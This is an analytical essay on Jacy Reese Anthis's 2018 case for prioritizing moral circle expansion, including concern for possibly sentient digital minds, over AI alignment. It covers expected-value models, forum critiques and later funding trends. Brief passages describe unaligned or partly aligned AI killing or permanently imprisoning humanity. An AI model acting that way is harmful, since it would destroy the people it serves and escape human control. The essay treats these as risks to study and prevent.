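# Jacy Reese Anthis's Case for Prioritizing Moral Circle Expansion over AI Alignment

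## The 2018 post and the choice it poses

The moral circle is the set of beings whose interests a person or society takes into account. Moral circle expansion is the effort to include beings whose interests people now mostly ignore. British campaigners against slavery widened the circle, and campaigners against factory farming are trying to widen it again. Some advocates hope it will one day include digital minds (minds that run on computers) if those minds turn out to have feelings.

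In a February 2018 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Jacy Reese, a researcher who now publishes as Jacy Reese Anthis, argued that people who want to improve the very distant future should tentatively prioritize moral circle expansion over AI alignment. AI alignment is the effort to make a highly capable AI behave as its designers want. Members of the effective altruism movement try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money, and many of them had come to see alignment as the obvious choice for anyone concerned with the far future.

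Anthis (2018), in *Why I Prioritize Moral Circle Expansion Over Reducing Extinction Risk*, gives two reasons for disagreeing. The first is that the far future does not look very good in expectation, with a significant chance that it will be very bad. The second is that moral circle expansion is highly neglected, among effective altruists and in society at large. "In expectation" means averaged over all the ways things could go, with each outcome weighted by its probability. A future that will probably turn out fine can still have a low expected value if the unlikely outcomes are bad enough. Anthis puts the expected value of the far future close to zero. He finds one argument against his position most compelling, which is that technical research might be easier to make progress on than social change.

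### From survival to the quality of the future

Anthis starts from the longtermist case for reducing extinction risk, which gives great weight to the far future and which he largely accepts. According to this argument, humanity could last for a very long time and spread to other stars, and a civilization of that size could contain an enormous amount of value. We face sizable risks of extinction in the coming decades, and extinction would eliminate all of that value. If a fairly small amount of extra money and work can lower those risks, doing so is among the most important things anyone can do.

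The case depends on the moral premise that bringing sentient beings into existence can be good, comparable to helping those who already exist. (A sentient being can have good or bad experiences, such as pleasure or suffering.) Philosophers dispute this premise, and many people have the intuition that we have reason to make existing people happy but no reason to create more happy people. Anthis notes the dispute but does not try to resolve it.

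He departs from this argument at its last step. One can agree that the far future matters enormously and that we can affect it without agreeing that we should work on survival. Roughly, the value of the far future is the number of beings in it multiplied by their average quality of life. A population risk is the risk that fewer morally relevant beings will exist, for example because of extinction, while a quality risk is the risk that the beings who do exist will have worse lives. If average quality of life is high, protecting the population does a great deal of good. If it is near zero, protecting the population achieves little, and if it is negative, a larger civilization makes the future worse.

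The most severe quality risks are what researchers call s-risks, risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all the suffering on Earth so far. Quality risks also include far less severe outcomes, such as a future in which most lives are much worse than they could have been.

The case for working on quality also depends less on one's view of population ethics. Someone who sees no value in creating extra happy beings can still want the beings who will exist anyway to have decent lives.

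### What the two terms cover

Anthis defines moral circle expansion as the strategy of affecting the far future by increasing humanity's concern for sentient beings who currently receive little consideration. This is narrower than ordinary usage because the aim has to be the far future. A campaigner who only wants better conditions for hens alive today may well widen the moral circle as a side effect, but isn't pursuing moral circle expansion in Anthis's sense. The strategy is one kind of values spreading, which includes any attempt to shift the values and behavior of humanity and its descendants to benefit the far future.

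The test for belonging in the moral circle is sentience. Anthis, then publishing as Reese, acknowledged in *The Question of Animal Sentience and Consciousness* that the term raises philosophical and empirical questions about exactly which beings it covers. He worries most about beings very unlike anything people naturally sympathize with. His example is a sophisticated program used to mine asteroids, which might be sentient but would have no facial expressions or other familiar signs of a mind.

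The case for expanding the moral circle parallels the case for survival. Humanity may create a vast number of sentient beings. The kind of civilization they live in depends heavily on our values and behavior, and it is uncertain whether many of them will receive the consideration their sentience warrants. Anthis adds that a fairly small amount of extra resources seems able to widen the circle. The argument depends heavily on this last claim, which is an empirical one about social change.

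Anthis uses "AI alignment" to mean the strategy of affecting the far future by making it more likely that humanity creates an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that behaves as its designers want. An AGI is a system that can do all kinds of intellectual work. Other writers use "alignment" to mean something closer to "having good values", and much of Anthis's argument depends on the difference.

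Suppose a company builds an AGI to run its asteroid mines, and the cheapest way to do the work is to use millions of small programs that learn through something like pain. The designers, if asked, would say that programs don't matter. An AGI that does exactly what these designers want will run the mines this way. By the definition, alignment has succeeded, but the programs are no better off. Designers who cared about such minds, or a society around them that did, would have helped. Gregory Lewis, the post's most prominent critic, doubts that the designers' own prejudices would carry over to the AGI so directly.

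Conversely, caring about digital minds does not help an engineer make a machine do what the engineer intends, so Anthis treats moral circle expansion and AI alignment as fairly distinct areas of work. They overlap somewhat, since an AI that follows its designers will tend to promote their values, but he leaves that effect out of the comparison.

The post covers only alignment, not AI safety in the broad sense, which means anything that makes good outcomes from AI more likely and could include moral circle expansion itself. Anthis also sets aside work aimed specifically at preventing an unaligned AI from causing astronomical suffering. He finds this work interesting but is unsure how much progress anyone can make on it.

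The post's most consequential omission is a full discussion of what an unaligned AI would do. Anthis recognizes that an unaligned AGI could leave a universe full of sentient beings, and that an aligned one could in principle end civilization if its designers believed that even the best achievable future was worse than none. But he writes mostly as if failed alignment meant something like extinction, because most effective altruists working on alignment seemed to picture it that way. Their textbook case is an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. He says a fuller treatment would make the post far more complicated without changing many of the conclusions.

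He may be wrong about that. If an unaligned AI leaves an empty universe, alignment addresses a population risk, and its value depends on how good the human future would be. If an unaligned AI creates sentient beings of its own, say as a workforce for making paperclips, alignment also affects the quality of the future, and the two causes become harder to separate. The post's titles also vary in how closely they tie alignment to extinction risk. The copy on the website of Anthis's organization has "reducing extinction risk through artificial intelligence alignment" in its title, while the Forum version came to have just "artificial intelligence alignment".

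### How the post came about

Before he favored moral circle expansion, Anthis prioritized AI alignment and building the effective altruism movement. He writes that he changed his mind after considering how bias might have shaped his views, in particular speciesism (giving a being's interests less weight because of its species) and a wish to go along with his friends in the movement. He then went back to the arguments and decided that he had been "way off".

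In June 2017, Anthis and Kelly Witwicki launched the Sentience Institute, a think tank that studies how advocates can most effectively expand the moral circle. Witwicki and Reese (2017) announced that the institute would mostly do research in the near term, with some talks and other outreach to promote the results.

Lewis was interested in the topic and gave the institute $1,000 on condition that the post appear on the Forum. He decided to do this before Anthis had written the post, and the gift did not imply agreement with its content. Lewis also reviewed the draft, and Anthis edited it in response, but the post did not persuade Lewis, who explained why in the comments.

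Anthis says the post mostly gathers existing arguments and adds his views on them, which are mostly intuitions. He lists it as an example of the armchair research that he thinks effective altruists overvalue. He also has an obvious conflict of interest, since the conclusion favors the line of work of an institute he had just co-founded. He doesn't hide this, and he devotes a long section to the biases that might push a person toward either cause. Still, the post is better read as an account of where people disagree, with one informed person's guesses, than as a body of evidence.

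Three years later, Anthis and the philosopher Eze Paez published a more formal version, *Moral circle expansion*, in the journal *Futures*. The paper describes the harms that a narrow moral circle could do to future beings as existential risks. This wording puts moral circle expansion in a category that effective altruists already treated as a priority, whereas the 2018 post had presented it as a rival.

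### Tomasik and Christiano

The dispute was five years old when Anthis joined it. According to the Forum's reference entry *Moral advocacy* (another name for values spreading), the dispute began on April 6, 2013, when Brian Tomasik, who writes mainly about how to reduce suffering, published "Values Spreading Is Often More Important than Extinction Risk" on the website Reducing Suffering.

Tomasik's argument concerns an imaginary person called Bob, who wants to fill the universe with hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible. (Tomasik's own word is "utilitronium".) Most people find this idea pointless or even dystopian, so survival alone will probably not get Bob what he wants. Say that N people are competing to shape the future and that U of them share Bob's goal. Let P be the probability that humans colonize space. Count a universe full of hedonium as worth 1 to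 Bob, and an empty universe, or one filled with what other people want, as worth roughly 0. The expected value of the future, by Bob's lights, is then

P × U/N.

Bob can try to raise either factor. If his work against extinction raises P by a proportion X, he gains X × P × U/N. If he instead persuades people and raises the number of supporters by a proportion Y, he gains Y × P × U/N. Only X and Y differ, so Bob should choose whichever work achieves the larger percentage increase. Tomasik guessed that a multi-million-dollar organization working against extinction would be lucky to raise P by 0.1%, whereas one promoting hedonium might add 1%, 5% or 10% to a very small group of supporters. The advantage depends on the group being small. If there were already 50 million supporters, the same budget might win over 50,000 more, an increase of only 0.1%.

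If other futures have some value E to Bob, rather than none, work against extinction looks better than before by a factor of 1 + E/(U/N). In Tomasik's example, E is one ten-thousandth and supporters are one in a hundred thousand, which gives a factor of 11. He thought persuasion would still easily be the better choice, because with so few supporters X might be a thousandth of Y or less.

These numbers are guesses, and the model only partly applies to moral circle expansion. Many people already have some concern for animals, so that concern is harder to increase by a large percentage than concern for hedonium. Concern for digital minds, however, was still rare enough in 2018 for the reasoning to apply. The worst outcome in Bob's calculation is worth zero, but Anthis adds the possibility that some futures are worth less than zero, in which case raising P can do harm.

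Both versions face the objection that values change constantly, so today's advocacy may leave no trace in the far future. Tomasik conceded that this is very likely. But there is some chance of value lock-in, a point after which a civilization's values become very hard to change, for instance because a single power takes control and can preserve its goals. Anthis relies on the same idea to explain why the work can't wait until AI is safe. AI designers might fix the values of an AGI. Colonizing ships might travel too fast for later changes in values to reach them, or society might become too vast and scattered for social movements to work as they do on Earth. If any of this happens, the moral circle at that moment matters far more than the moral circle a century earlier or later.

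Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Tomasik in June 2013 with *Against moral advocacy* (Christiano 2013). He doubted that anyone could reliably change long-term social values, whether to make people care more about animals or about God. But his main point was that success would not be particularly desirable. In *Arguments for and against moral advocacy*, Baumann summarizes the reasoning as a claim about zero-sum games: if we spread our values, other groups will spread opposing ones, and the efforts cancel out. This has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither competed.

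In response to the reply, Tomasik added a note to the top of his essay disowning it insofar as it encourages people to defect in such dilemmas. He made an exception for using arguments and thought experiments to help people discover what they really care about, which he thought everyone should welcome. By late July he had also drafted *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik 2013), which argues for bargaining between value systems instead of winner-takes-all conflict.

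By 2018, anyone arguing for moral circle expansion had to explain why it was not another zero-sum contest. Baumann had argued the year before that values are almost never exact opposites, that nobody wants to minimize welfare, and that a wider moral circle harms no one in expectation. That last claim seems too quick to me, because a society that counts its digital workers has to spend resources on their welfare, and somebody has to give those resources up. Anthis makes the more modest point that when he brings the subject up, nobody tells him, "But I like to keep my moral circle small!" He thinks people care deeply about their religion or their family's welfare, but that a narrow moral circle is usually a casual habit they don't mind changing. He accepts that this is less true of the farthest expansions, to insects and simple computer programs, which are the ones closest to the minds he worries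 about most.

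## How good the far future would be

Anthis calls effective altruists' usual optimism about the far future "a tragically unexamined assumption." He estimates its value at close to zero, based on more than a dozen considerations that he lists in order of how strongly he expects to disagree with the optimists.

"Close to zero" has to be a relative claim. Possible futures range from dystopia across the universe to utopia across the universe. Anthis notes that everything between modern Earth and its negative counterpart takes up a tiny fraction of that range, so an expected value within that fraction would be a coincidence. His argument only needs the expected value to be small compared with that of the futures people hope for.

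### Why powerful beings might mistreat weaker ones

Anthis expects the moral circle to keep growing. He thinks powerful beings in the far future will probably care a lot about their equivalents of elephants and chimpanzees, but he worries about small or strange minds that lack that appeal. In a footnote, he puts the chance that the circle will fail to reach all sentient beings at around 5–30%, though he says he isn't prepared to justify the figure. He also describes this failure in economic terms, as a low willingness to pay for the welfare of such minds. By that standard, a society could believe that its asteroid-mining programs have feelings and still fail them by spending nothing on their comfort.

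Filling a universe with suffering takes more than indifference, because someone has to create the minds that suffer. Anthis thinks someone probably will. Powerful beings could use weaker ones for labor, experiments, or recreation such as safaris and war games. They could also create and torture beings that a rival cares about, as a threat. His evidence is that the strong have exploited the weak throughout human history and long before it, and he sees little reason for this to stop.

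These minds might also suffer intensely, because their suffering could be useful. Anthis thinks evolution on Earth suggests that punishment can motivate more strongly than reward, so people designing a workforce might use suffering to motivate it. But he admits that the strength of punishment may be an accident of evolution that designed minds would not share. People who enjoy seeing good triumph over evil might also simulate such stories with characters who really suffer, and tell themselves that the characters feel nothing.

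One commenter on the post found this vague and asked why more powerful minds would mistreat less powerful ones. Anthis replied that he was short of time, and that some people fear that describing such futures makes them more likely. Several people had wanted him to give even less detail. His explanation is fair, but it leaves one of the most important steps in the argument with little support.

Optimists often argue that technology will make exploitation obsolete. For example, animals are an inefficient way to turn feed into food, so a more advanced society will probably find something cheaper than factory farming. Anthis agrees that the factory farming of biological animals is unlikely to last into the far future, but he is more concerned about similar systems that are more efficient. He also thinks people get more satisfaction from power over sentient beings than from power over barren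 landscapes, and better technology doesn't remove that motive.

Another commenter pointed out that the outcome may depend on which technology comes first. If engineers understand AI algorithms well, they can build a simple asteroid miner that probably feels nothing. If AI progress is slow and brain emulation (running a copy of a person's brain on a computer) comes first, the miner might be an emulated person. Efficiency protects weaker minds only when the most efficient mind for the job isn't sentient, and nobody knows how often that will be true.

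### What "close to zero" requires

A 5–30% chance of failure does not by itself bring the expected value close to zero. Anthis offers no calculation, but a simple one with invented values shows what else he needs to assume.

Suppose that only two futures are possible. One has a wide moral circle and is worth +1. The other has a narrow circle and is worth −L, where L measures how bad it is compared with how good the wide-circle future is. If q is the probability of the narrow-circle future, the expected value is

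(1 − q) − qL.

This equals zero when L = (1 − q)/q.

| Chance of a narrow circle (q) | L needed for an expected value of zero | Expected value if L = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 0.9 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.8 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.6 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 0.4 |

If bad futures are only as bad as good ones are good, the expected value stays clearly positive even when the narrow-circle future has a 30% probability, the top of Anthis's range. For the expected value to fall to zero at 30%, the narrow-circle future would have to be more than twice as bad as the wide-circle future is good, and at 5% it would have to be nineteen times as bad. His estimate therefore depends at least as much on an asymmetry between good and bad futures as on the probability in his footnote.

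The two-future model may overstate how good the far future would be, however. A wide moral circle doesn't guarantee a very good future, and many civilizations might contain little happiness or suffering compared with what was possible. If half of all futures are worth roughly nothing, 30% have a narrow circle and only 20% are worth +1, the break-even value of L falls to about 0.7. The expected value could then be negative even if narrow-circle futures were less bad than good futures are good. If half are still worth nothing but only 5% have a narrow circle, the break-even value is 9. The share of futures that would be very good therefore matters a lot, and Anthis gives no estimate of it.

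Anthis suggests that because our evidence is so speculative, any estimate of the far future's value should move toward the middle of the possible range, and so toward zero. But weak evidence should leave people close to their starting assumptions, which may not be neutral. Someone who assumes that intelligent beings usually arrange the world to suit themselves will end up mildly optimistic.

### Hedonium and dolorium

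The best and worst futures people have described involve hedonium and its opposite, dolorium, which is matter arranged to produce as much suffering as possible. The commenter Michael_S argued that estimates of the future's value should depend mostly on these two possibilities, because suffering that arises as a by-product, among workers for example, could hardly match the effect of deliberately filling the universe with minds built for pleasure or pain. He concluded that if hedonium is more likely than dolorium, the future is very likely good on balance.

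Anthis agrees that hedonium is more likely than dolorium, though by less than optimists tend to assume. People seem more inclined to create happiness for its own sake, but dolorium could be more useful, especially for threatening rivals. People could also promise to create hedonium in return for something, but Anthis thinks threats are more motivating and easier to carry out, since destroying things is easier than creating them. However, social norms often favor promises, and successful threats don't have to be carried out.

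Although hedonium is more likely than dolorium, the expected value of the far future could still be negative if dolorium is much worse than hedonium is good. If a civilization is ten times as likely to produce hedonium as to produce dolorium with the same resources, the expected value is negative when the dolorium is more than ten times as bad as the hedonium is good. Anthis thinks that dolorium made with 100 joules of energy would be far worse than hedonium made with the same energy would be good.

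This confused the commenter zdgroff, who asked whether hedonium was by definition as good as dolorium was bad. Another commenter, MetricSulfateFive, explained that the comparison assumes equal energy but not equal amounts of happiness and suffering, and Anthis confirmed this. Earlier in the exchange, Anthis had conceded that he would probably consider the far future at least moderately positive if someone convinced him that these two possibilities matter far more than everything else, and that the good of hedonium fully matches the harm of dolorium.

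Anthis expects the asymmetry because of evidence that suffering is easier to come by than happiness, which he thinks the optimists underestimate. He says he largely shares their view of how much happiness it takes to make up for a given amount of suffering. As evidence, he notes that wild animals seem to experience much more suffering than happiness, and that corporations seem to care more about downsides than upsides. He also compares his best guesses of what a planet optimized for suffering and one optimized for happiness would look like.

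A commenter who thought the two should be equal by default examined a couple of evolutionary arguments for the asymmetry:

- The worst thing that can happen to an animal's genes is much worse than the best thing, so pain should be stronger than pleasure. The commenter doubted this. Winning a large harem might be as great a genetic gain as death is a loss, and many animals do risk death for it. An animal that dies without offspring also still passes on some of its genes through relatives.
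- An animal in bliss may stay put and neglect to eat or sleep, whereas an animal in agony merely avoids whatever caused it. Natural selection would then limit pleasure more than pain. The commenter found this stronger, but thought it depended heavily on how one defines the states involved.

Even if the argument about bliss is right, it supports Anthis less than it seems to. Hedonium doesn't need to find food or escape predators. If evolution limited pleasure because blissful animals would fail to feed themselves, a designer could remove that limit, and we could learn little from wild animals about how much pleasure is possible. The evidence from nature is more relevant to minds that have to do something, such as a digital workforce trained through reward and punishment. That gives some reason to fear suffering as a by-product, which is the kind Michael_S thinks will matter least.

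A different commenter used Anthis's concern for small minds to argue against his pessimism. If simple minds count as much as complex ones, the most efficient way to produce happiness is probably to create vast numbers of simple, happy minds. A civilization that ignored them and used its resources on large minds would lose most of the happiness it could have created. The commenter argued that even a 10% loss would outweigh the incidental suffering of workers. On this view, a narrow moral circle is still a disaster, but mainly because of the happiness it fails to create. In the example above, the narrow-circle future would be worth between 0 and +1 instead of −L, and both survival and a wider circle would be worth pursuing.

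Some people would not accept a week of the worst possible torture in return for any amount of happiness, and they think a perfectly rational person would refuse too. For them, no finite L is large enough, and even a small chance of extreme suffering can make the future bad. Anthis doesn't rely on this view, which would make his probability estimates almost irrelevant.

All of these comparisons assume that one could, in principle, add up the happiness and suffering of a distant civilization. A commenter called itaibn doubted this, because programs that learn from rewards behave the same way if one adds a constant to every reward, or multiplies them all by a positive number and adjusts the learning rate. One therefore can't tell from the rewards whether one program feels more pleasure than another. Counting minds may be no easier, because a far-future civilization might not divide into separate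 individuals, and it is unclear how many times an experience occurs when several computers run identical copies of a program.

Mike Johnson, another commenter, accepted much of this for theories on which consciousness is a kind of computation. He thought the problem would disappear if consciousness is a physical property, because pleasure and pain might then be as well defined everywhere as electric charge. In reply, itaibn compared them to the direction of the bonds in an ice crystal, which is well defined only until the ice melts. If itaibn is right, neither the optimists nor Anthis can base their case on a total of pleasure and pain.

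### Whether survival keeps our options open

Someone unsure whether the future will be good might still want humanity to survive so that wiser people can decide later. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, had argued that future generations would have far more time to study whether civilization should expand, stay the same size or shrink, and that extinction would take that choice away from them.

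Anthis thinks the argument that survival is valuable because it keeps options open assumes what it is supposed to prove. Survival keeps bad options open as well as good ones. The options are valuable only if later people do the research, make good decisions based on it and can carry them out. He grants that keeping options open is often sensible. Effective altruists, for example, tend to do good things with their careers, so career flexibility is worth having. Flexibility is less clearly worth having when we don't know whether the people choosing will do good or harm.

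The dispute is easier to see with numbers. Take the break-even case above, with a 30% chance of a narrow circle. Good futures add 0.7 to the expected value and bad futures subtract 0.7. Now suppose that later people can end their civilization before most of its value or harm has come about. Let c be the chance that they end a bad one, and e the chance that they end a good one by mistake. The expected value becomes

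0.7(1 − e) − 0.7(1 − c) = 0.7(c − e).

The option has positive value as long as later people are more likely to stop a bad future than a good one. This assumption is much weaker than assuming the future will be very good, so 80,000 Hours' argument isn't quite as circular as Anthis makes it sound.

But the option to stop may not be worth much, because the people in charge of a narrow-circle future don't count its victims. They could study their civilization carefully, find that everyone they care about is flourishing, and carry on. If there is a 10% chance that they would stop, and they never end a good future by mistake, the expected value is only 0.07. Whether further reflection would lead them to notice the victims is a separate dispute.

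Anthis also points out that once a civilization has built a general AI or spread beyond the solar system, ending it could become hard or impossible. He still thinks most people would see more options in such a civilization than in extinction, since it could take many more forms.

Anthis says the argument for keeping options open is stronger in two situations. If most extinction risk falls within the next few years, the people who do the research afterwards may be today's effective altruists, whose judgment a reader might trust. And if the future is bad only because of outside forces, such as aliens or evolutionary trends, a reader can expect a bad future and still trust humans to choose well. Anthis considers this combination of views unlikely.

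### The later debate over survival and quality

Also in 2018, Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz argued the opposite, that reducing extinction risk has positive expected value. The disagreement continued in the Effective Altruism Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week*, held from March 17 to 23, 2025, in which users voted on whether it is better, on the margin, to reduce the chance of our extinction than to increase the value of futures where we survive. "On the margin" meant that voters should think about the next talented person or funder with no prior preference.

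The organizers took "our" to cover all intelligent life originating on Earth, including digital minds. William MacAskill, a philosopher who took part, pointed out that under this definition, intelligent life survives even if an AI kills every human and builds its own civilization. Most work on AI safety and alignment would then count as improving futures where "we" survive. A person could therefore vote for quality over survival because they think stopping a superintelligent AI from killing everyone matters most.

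This makes it harder to excuse Anthis for mostly leaving such civilizations out of his post. Even if the human future were worth nothing on average, alignment could still be extremely valuable if the future under an unaligned AI would be terrible.

Some users objected to using moral value to define extinction. The organizers had considered counting an AI takeover as extinction only if the AI was not conscious or morally valuable, and one user replied that people who don't believe in objective moral facts might never agree on which scenarios qualified.

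Voters' reasons in the *Discussion Thread* often echoed the 2018 exchange. One warned that the future could be really bad if we treat digital minds as we now treat livestock. Another thought the future's value was probably positive, "but not robustly so", because the historical record is ambiguous, and considered efforts to improve it a safer bet if they can succeed. Several people voted for reducing extinction risk because they doubted that anyone can deliberately improve the far future. Their doubt is about whether such work can succeed, so it doesn't challenge Anthis's estimate of how good the future would be.

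One voter argued that we should hesitate to impose our vision of the future, because visions that seemed unobjectionable a century ago would probably look bad today. By contrast, the voter said, most moral views recommend preventing extinction. To support his pessimism, Anthis similarly notes that many people in the past would dislike what morality has become. But as another user pointed out in response to the voter, if we expect later generations to find our values bad, we have less reason to be confident that a future built on them is worth saving.

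When one pessimist wrote that reducing extinction risk merely multiplies the negative value of the future, another user asked why they didn't work to increase the risk. Someone answered that this would be hard to do without breaking good rules, such as not lying or killing people. Another suggestion was to argue publicly against extinction-risk work, which breaks no such rule. Anthis's strategy avoids the problem because a person can widen the moral circle without wanting anyone to die.

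One critic on the event's page doubted that the question was useful, arguing that few projects clearly serve only survival or only quality, and that weighing extinction against other goals in public would alienate potential allies. The Forum planned a debate for March 2026 that was closer to Anthis's original concern. In *Help me refine the Forum's-choice debate topic*, Tremlett (2026) asked users to help word a statement that a world where AI goes well for humans will, by default, also go well for other sentient beings.

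## Comparing the two kinds of work

Effective altruists usually compare causes by scale (how much good success would do), tractability (how much progress extra work would bring) and neglectedness (how little other people are doing). Anthis thinks the two causes differ little in scale. He considers alignment slightly more tractable and moral circle expansion more neglected, and he thinks the difference in neglectedness matters more. He also considers cooperation and bias.

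### Scale

Preventing extinction replaces an empty future, worth zero, with whatever future people go on to create. The most this can add is the value of the best possible future. A wider moral circle could in principle turn one of the worst futures into one of the best. If the worst future is as bad as the best one is good, changing the worst into the best adds twice as much value.

Anthis calls this a fairly weak consideration, because causes often differ by a factor of ten or a thousand, and because the answer changes with arbitrary choices about what counts as alignment. He is right to give it little weight, but the factor of two doesn't fit his other views. It holds only if the best and worst futures are equally far from zero, and he expects suffering to be much easier to produce than happiness. If the worst future is nine times as bad as the best one is good, the distance between them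 is ten times the distance from zero to the best. Even so, nobody expects an extra year of advocacy to move civilization from one extreme to the other, so the full range is a poor guide to what more work would achieve.

Moral circle expansion loses its advantage in scale if an unaligned AI would fill the future with suffering beings, because alignment could then also make the difference between a very bad future and a very good one. But Anthis cites a speculative analysis by Tomasik that weakly suggests an aligned AI would lead to more suffering in expectation than an unaligned one.

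One commenter described a "valley of bad alignment" that would make partial success dangerous. The valley is on a graph of how good a general AI turns out to be against the effort people put into aligning it. With no effort, we get a paperclip maximizer that kills everyone quickly and causes little lasting suffering. With some effort, we might get an AI that understands the importance of human survival but none of our other values, and it might imprison us forever. The outcome becomes good only with much more effort.

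The shape of this graph is a guess, and even if it is right, whether more alignment work helps depends on where the field already is on the graph. Someone who thinks the field is still heading down into the valley has a reason to stay away, while someone who thinks it has reached the bottom has an especially strong reason to help. Nobody can choose the no-effort end, because many people already work on alignment and will continue whatever a new researcher decides.

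Anthis also guesses that moral circle expansion matters in somewhat more possible futures than alignment does. Expansion would still matter if nobody ever builds a general AI, or if AI develops so slowly that engineers can easily make it safe. He also includes futures in which an institution with little interest in alignment, such as a foreign government, builds a general AI. This last example is doubtful, because if the institution loses control of its AI, the institution's moral circle has no effect on what the AI does. Another commenter assumed that moral circle expansion is relevant only if someone has solved alignment. That is too strong, given the futures without general AI, but it is close to right for anyone who expects general AI soon.

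### Tractability

Alignment work is largely technical research, whereas moral circle expansion means changing people's attitudes and behavior. Anthis guesses that technical research is generally easier, and he calls this the strongest argument against his position. As evidence on the other side, he mentions that Silicon Valley spends large sums on research that often produces very little, while small groups with little money have organized revolutions in Egypt, Serbia and Turkey. But he doesn't rely on these examples, since plenty of technology has been developed cheaply and plenty of social change has been expensive.

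A commenter doubted that AI alignment is mainly technical work and moral circle expansion mainly social. Avoiding a race to build general AI is a social problem, and the best ways to widen the moral circle might be technical, such as growing meat without slaughter or developing a science for determining whether an AI feels joy or pain. Anthis replied that people can do far less to steer technology than social change. He argued that research on cultured meat probably just brings it to market sooner, and that for the far future, whether people ever adopt it matters more than when. However, the same reasoning applies to advocacy. If the moral circle would have widened eventually, a successful campaign also just speeds up the change, which makes a lasting difference only if values lock in before the change would have happened anyway.

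Another commenter suspected that activism had done less to widen the moral circle than Anthis thinks. In this account, slavery's defenders were the people who profited from it, and most of the Britons who opposed it had little to lose. Growing wealth then explains much of the progress, because people are more able to care about others when their own needs are secure, and because skilled workers are hard to coerce. The commenter also worried that activism can backfire when incentives favor cruelty, since people invent justifications, as slaveholders in the American South did with the Bible. The theory has little evidence behind it, but if it is right, it would be hard to extend moral concern to digital minds, because the owners of a cheap digital workforce would have a strong interest in believing that it feels nothing.

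Alignment also had the better track record in 2018. Anthis cites a paper on "logical induction" from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The method uses a process like a financial market to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved. His own Sentience Institute had more or less finished four projects: summaries of the evidence on questions about advocacy, case studies of the British antislavery movement and of nuclear power, and a US poll on animal farming. Anthis attributes most of the gap to alignment's greater resources, which is reasonable given that his institute was less than a year old.

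The benefits of alignment may also be more durable. If engineers build an AI that stays aligned, nobody has to repeat the work, whereas later generations can lose the concern for animals that earlier ones gained. Anthis gives this little weight, partly because he thinks there is a significant chance of value lock-in, which would preserve a wide moral circle too. Both causes can also backfire. A confrontational animal rights protest may put people off, and alignment research may make AI more capable in general, which makes an unaligned AI easier to build. Losing a decade this way could matter a great deal if alignment researchers needed the time, though one commenter dismissed the worry, arguing that even a decade's difference matters little on a cosmic timescale.

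### Timing

Anthis argues against leaving values until after we have safely built a general AI, mainly because of the prospect of value lock-in. He also doubts that we can rely on future people to do the work, since we can't make a deal with them in which we handle alignment and they widen the moral circle.

Whether advocacy about values can wait until after a general AI is built depends largely on whether its builders fix its values permanently. Anthis had the impression that people in AI safety wanted to avoid doing so, which would leave time for advocacy afterwards. But he suspected that many people would choose to fix the AI's values once they realized that they might dislike the values of the future.

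In a footnote, Anthis says that if general AI comes very soon, both causes become more urgent, but alignment work becomes less tractable because there may be too little time to solve alignment. He thinks moral circle expansion could more easily have a partial effect. The footnote matters more now than in 2018. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), many experts now think transformative AI may arrive sooner than they had expected, potentially within the next few years.

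The footnote's conclusion seems wrong to me, at least for futures where alignment fails completely. In those futures the AI doesn't act on its designers' values, so it doesn't matter whether they cared about digital minds. Moral circle expansion helps only if alignment at least partly succeeds. Social attitudes also tend to change slowly, so with a few years left, advocates would have to focus on the small number of people making the decisions.

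### Neglectedness

Causes that few people work on usually have more easy opportunities left. In 2018 Anthis knew of only one organization in effective altruism, his own, that worked explicitly on moral circle expansion. Alignment had MIRI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and parts of several other institutes and companies, including DeepMind and OpenAI.

The gap disappears if moral circle expansion is defined more broadly. Some of the best near-term work on widening the moral circle was farmed animal advocacy, and Animal Charity Evaluators and its top-rated charities had a combined budget of around $7.5 million in 2016. The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated that spending on all alignment work that year was around $6.6 million. A commenter asked why the definition shouldn't also include much of moral philosophy and social activism. Anthis replied that all such boundaries are fairly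 arbitrary, and that what matters is whether other people's work would use up the same opportunities.

Anthis also expected moral circle expansion to stay neglected, because humanity has a selfish interest in alignment. Nearly everyone would benefit from an AI that doesn't kill them, while the main beneficiaries of a wider moral circle can't fund or vote for it.

Alignment funding has grown greatly since then. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it was on track for over $1 billion in 2026. A single $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment research organization, was about 24 times the estimate for the entire field in 2016. The 13 funders in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) expected to give a total of about $1.85 billion in 2026. That total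 counts some money twice, because funders give to one another, and it covers much more than alignment in Anthis's narrow sense. For comparison, the British government's AI Security Institute reported £27 million in total support for its Alignment Project, which funds only alignment research.

Anthis was right that alignment would attract far more money, but self-interest explains only part of that funding. AI companies have contributed to the Alignment Project, for example, while Coefficient's money comes mainly from the philanthropists Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz.

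Funding for digital minds has also grown, from a much lower base. In May 2025, *Digital Sentience Funding Opportunities* announced a consortium led by Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. *Digital Minds in 2025* describes this as the first large-scale funding call specifically for work on AI consciousness, sentience and moral status. Longview's *Request for Proposals* (2026) opened a second round, and Media Rights Agenda's *Longview Philanthropy Opens Applications for Digital Minds Research, AI Ethics Grants* gives the typical grant size as $50,000 to $2 million. The field also has dedicated groups, such as Cambridge Digital Minds at the University of Cambridge, whose *Inter-AI Morality Prize* offers $20,000 for the best work on how AI systems treat one another.

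According to Manifund, Longview doesn't publish a total for its digital-minds fund, so an exact comparison isn't possible. But fifty grants of $2 million each would come to $100 million, a tenth of what Coefficient alone expected to commit in 2026.

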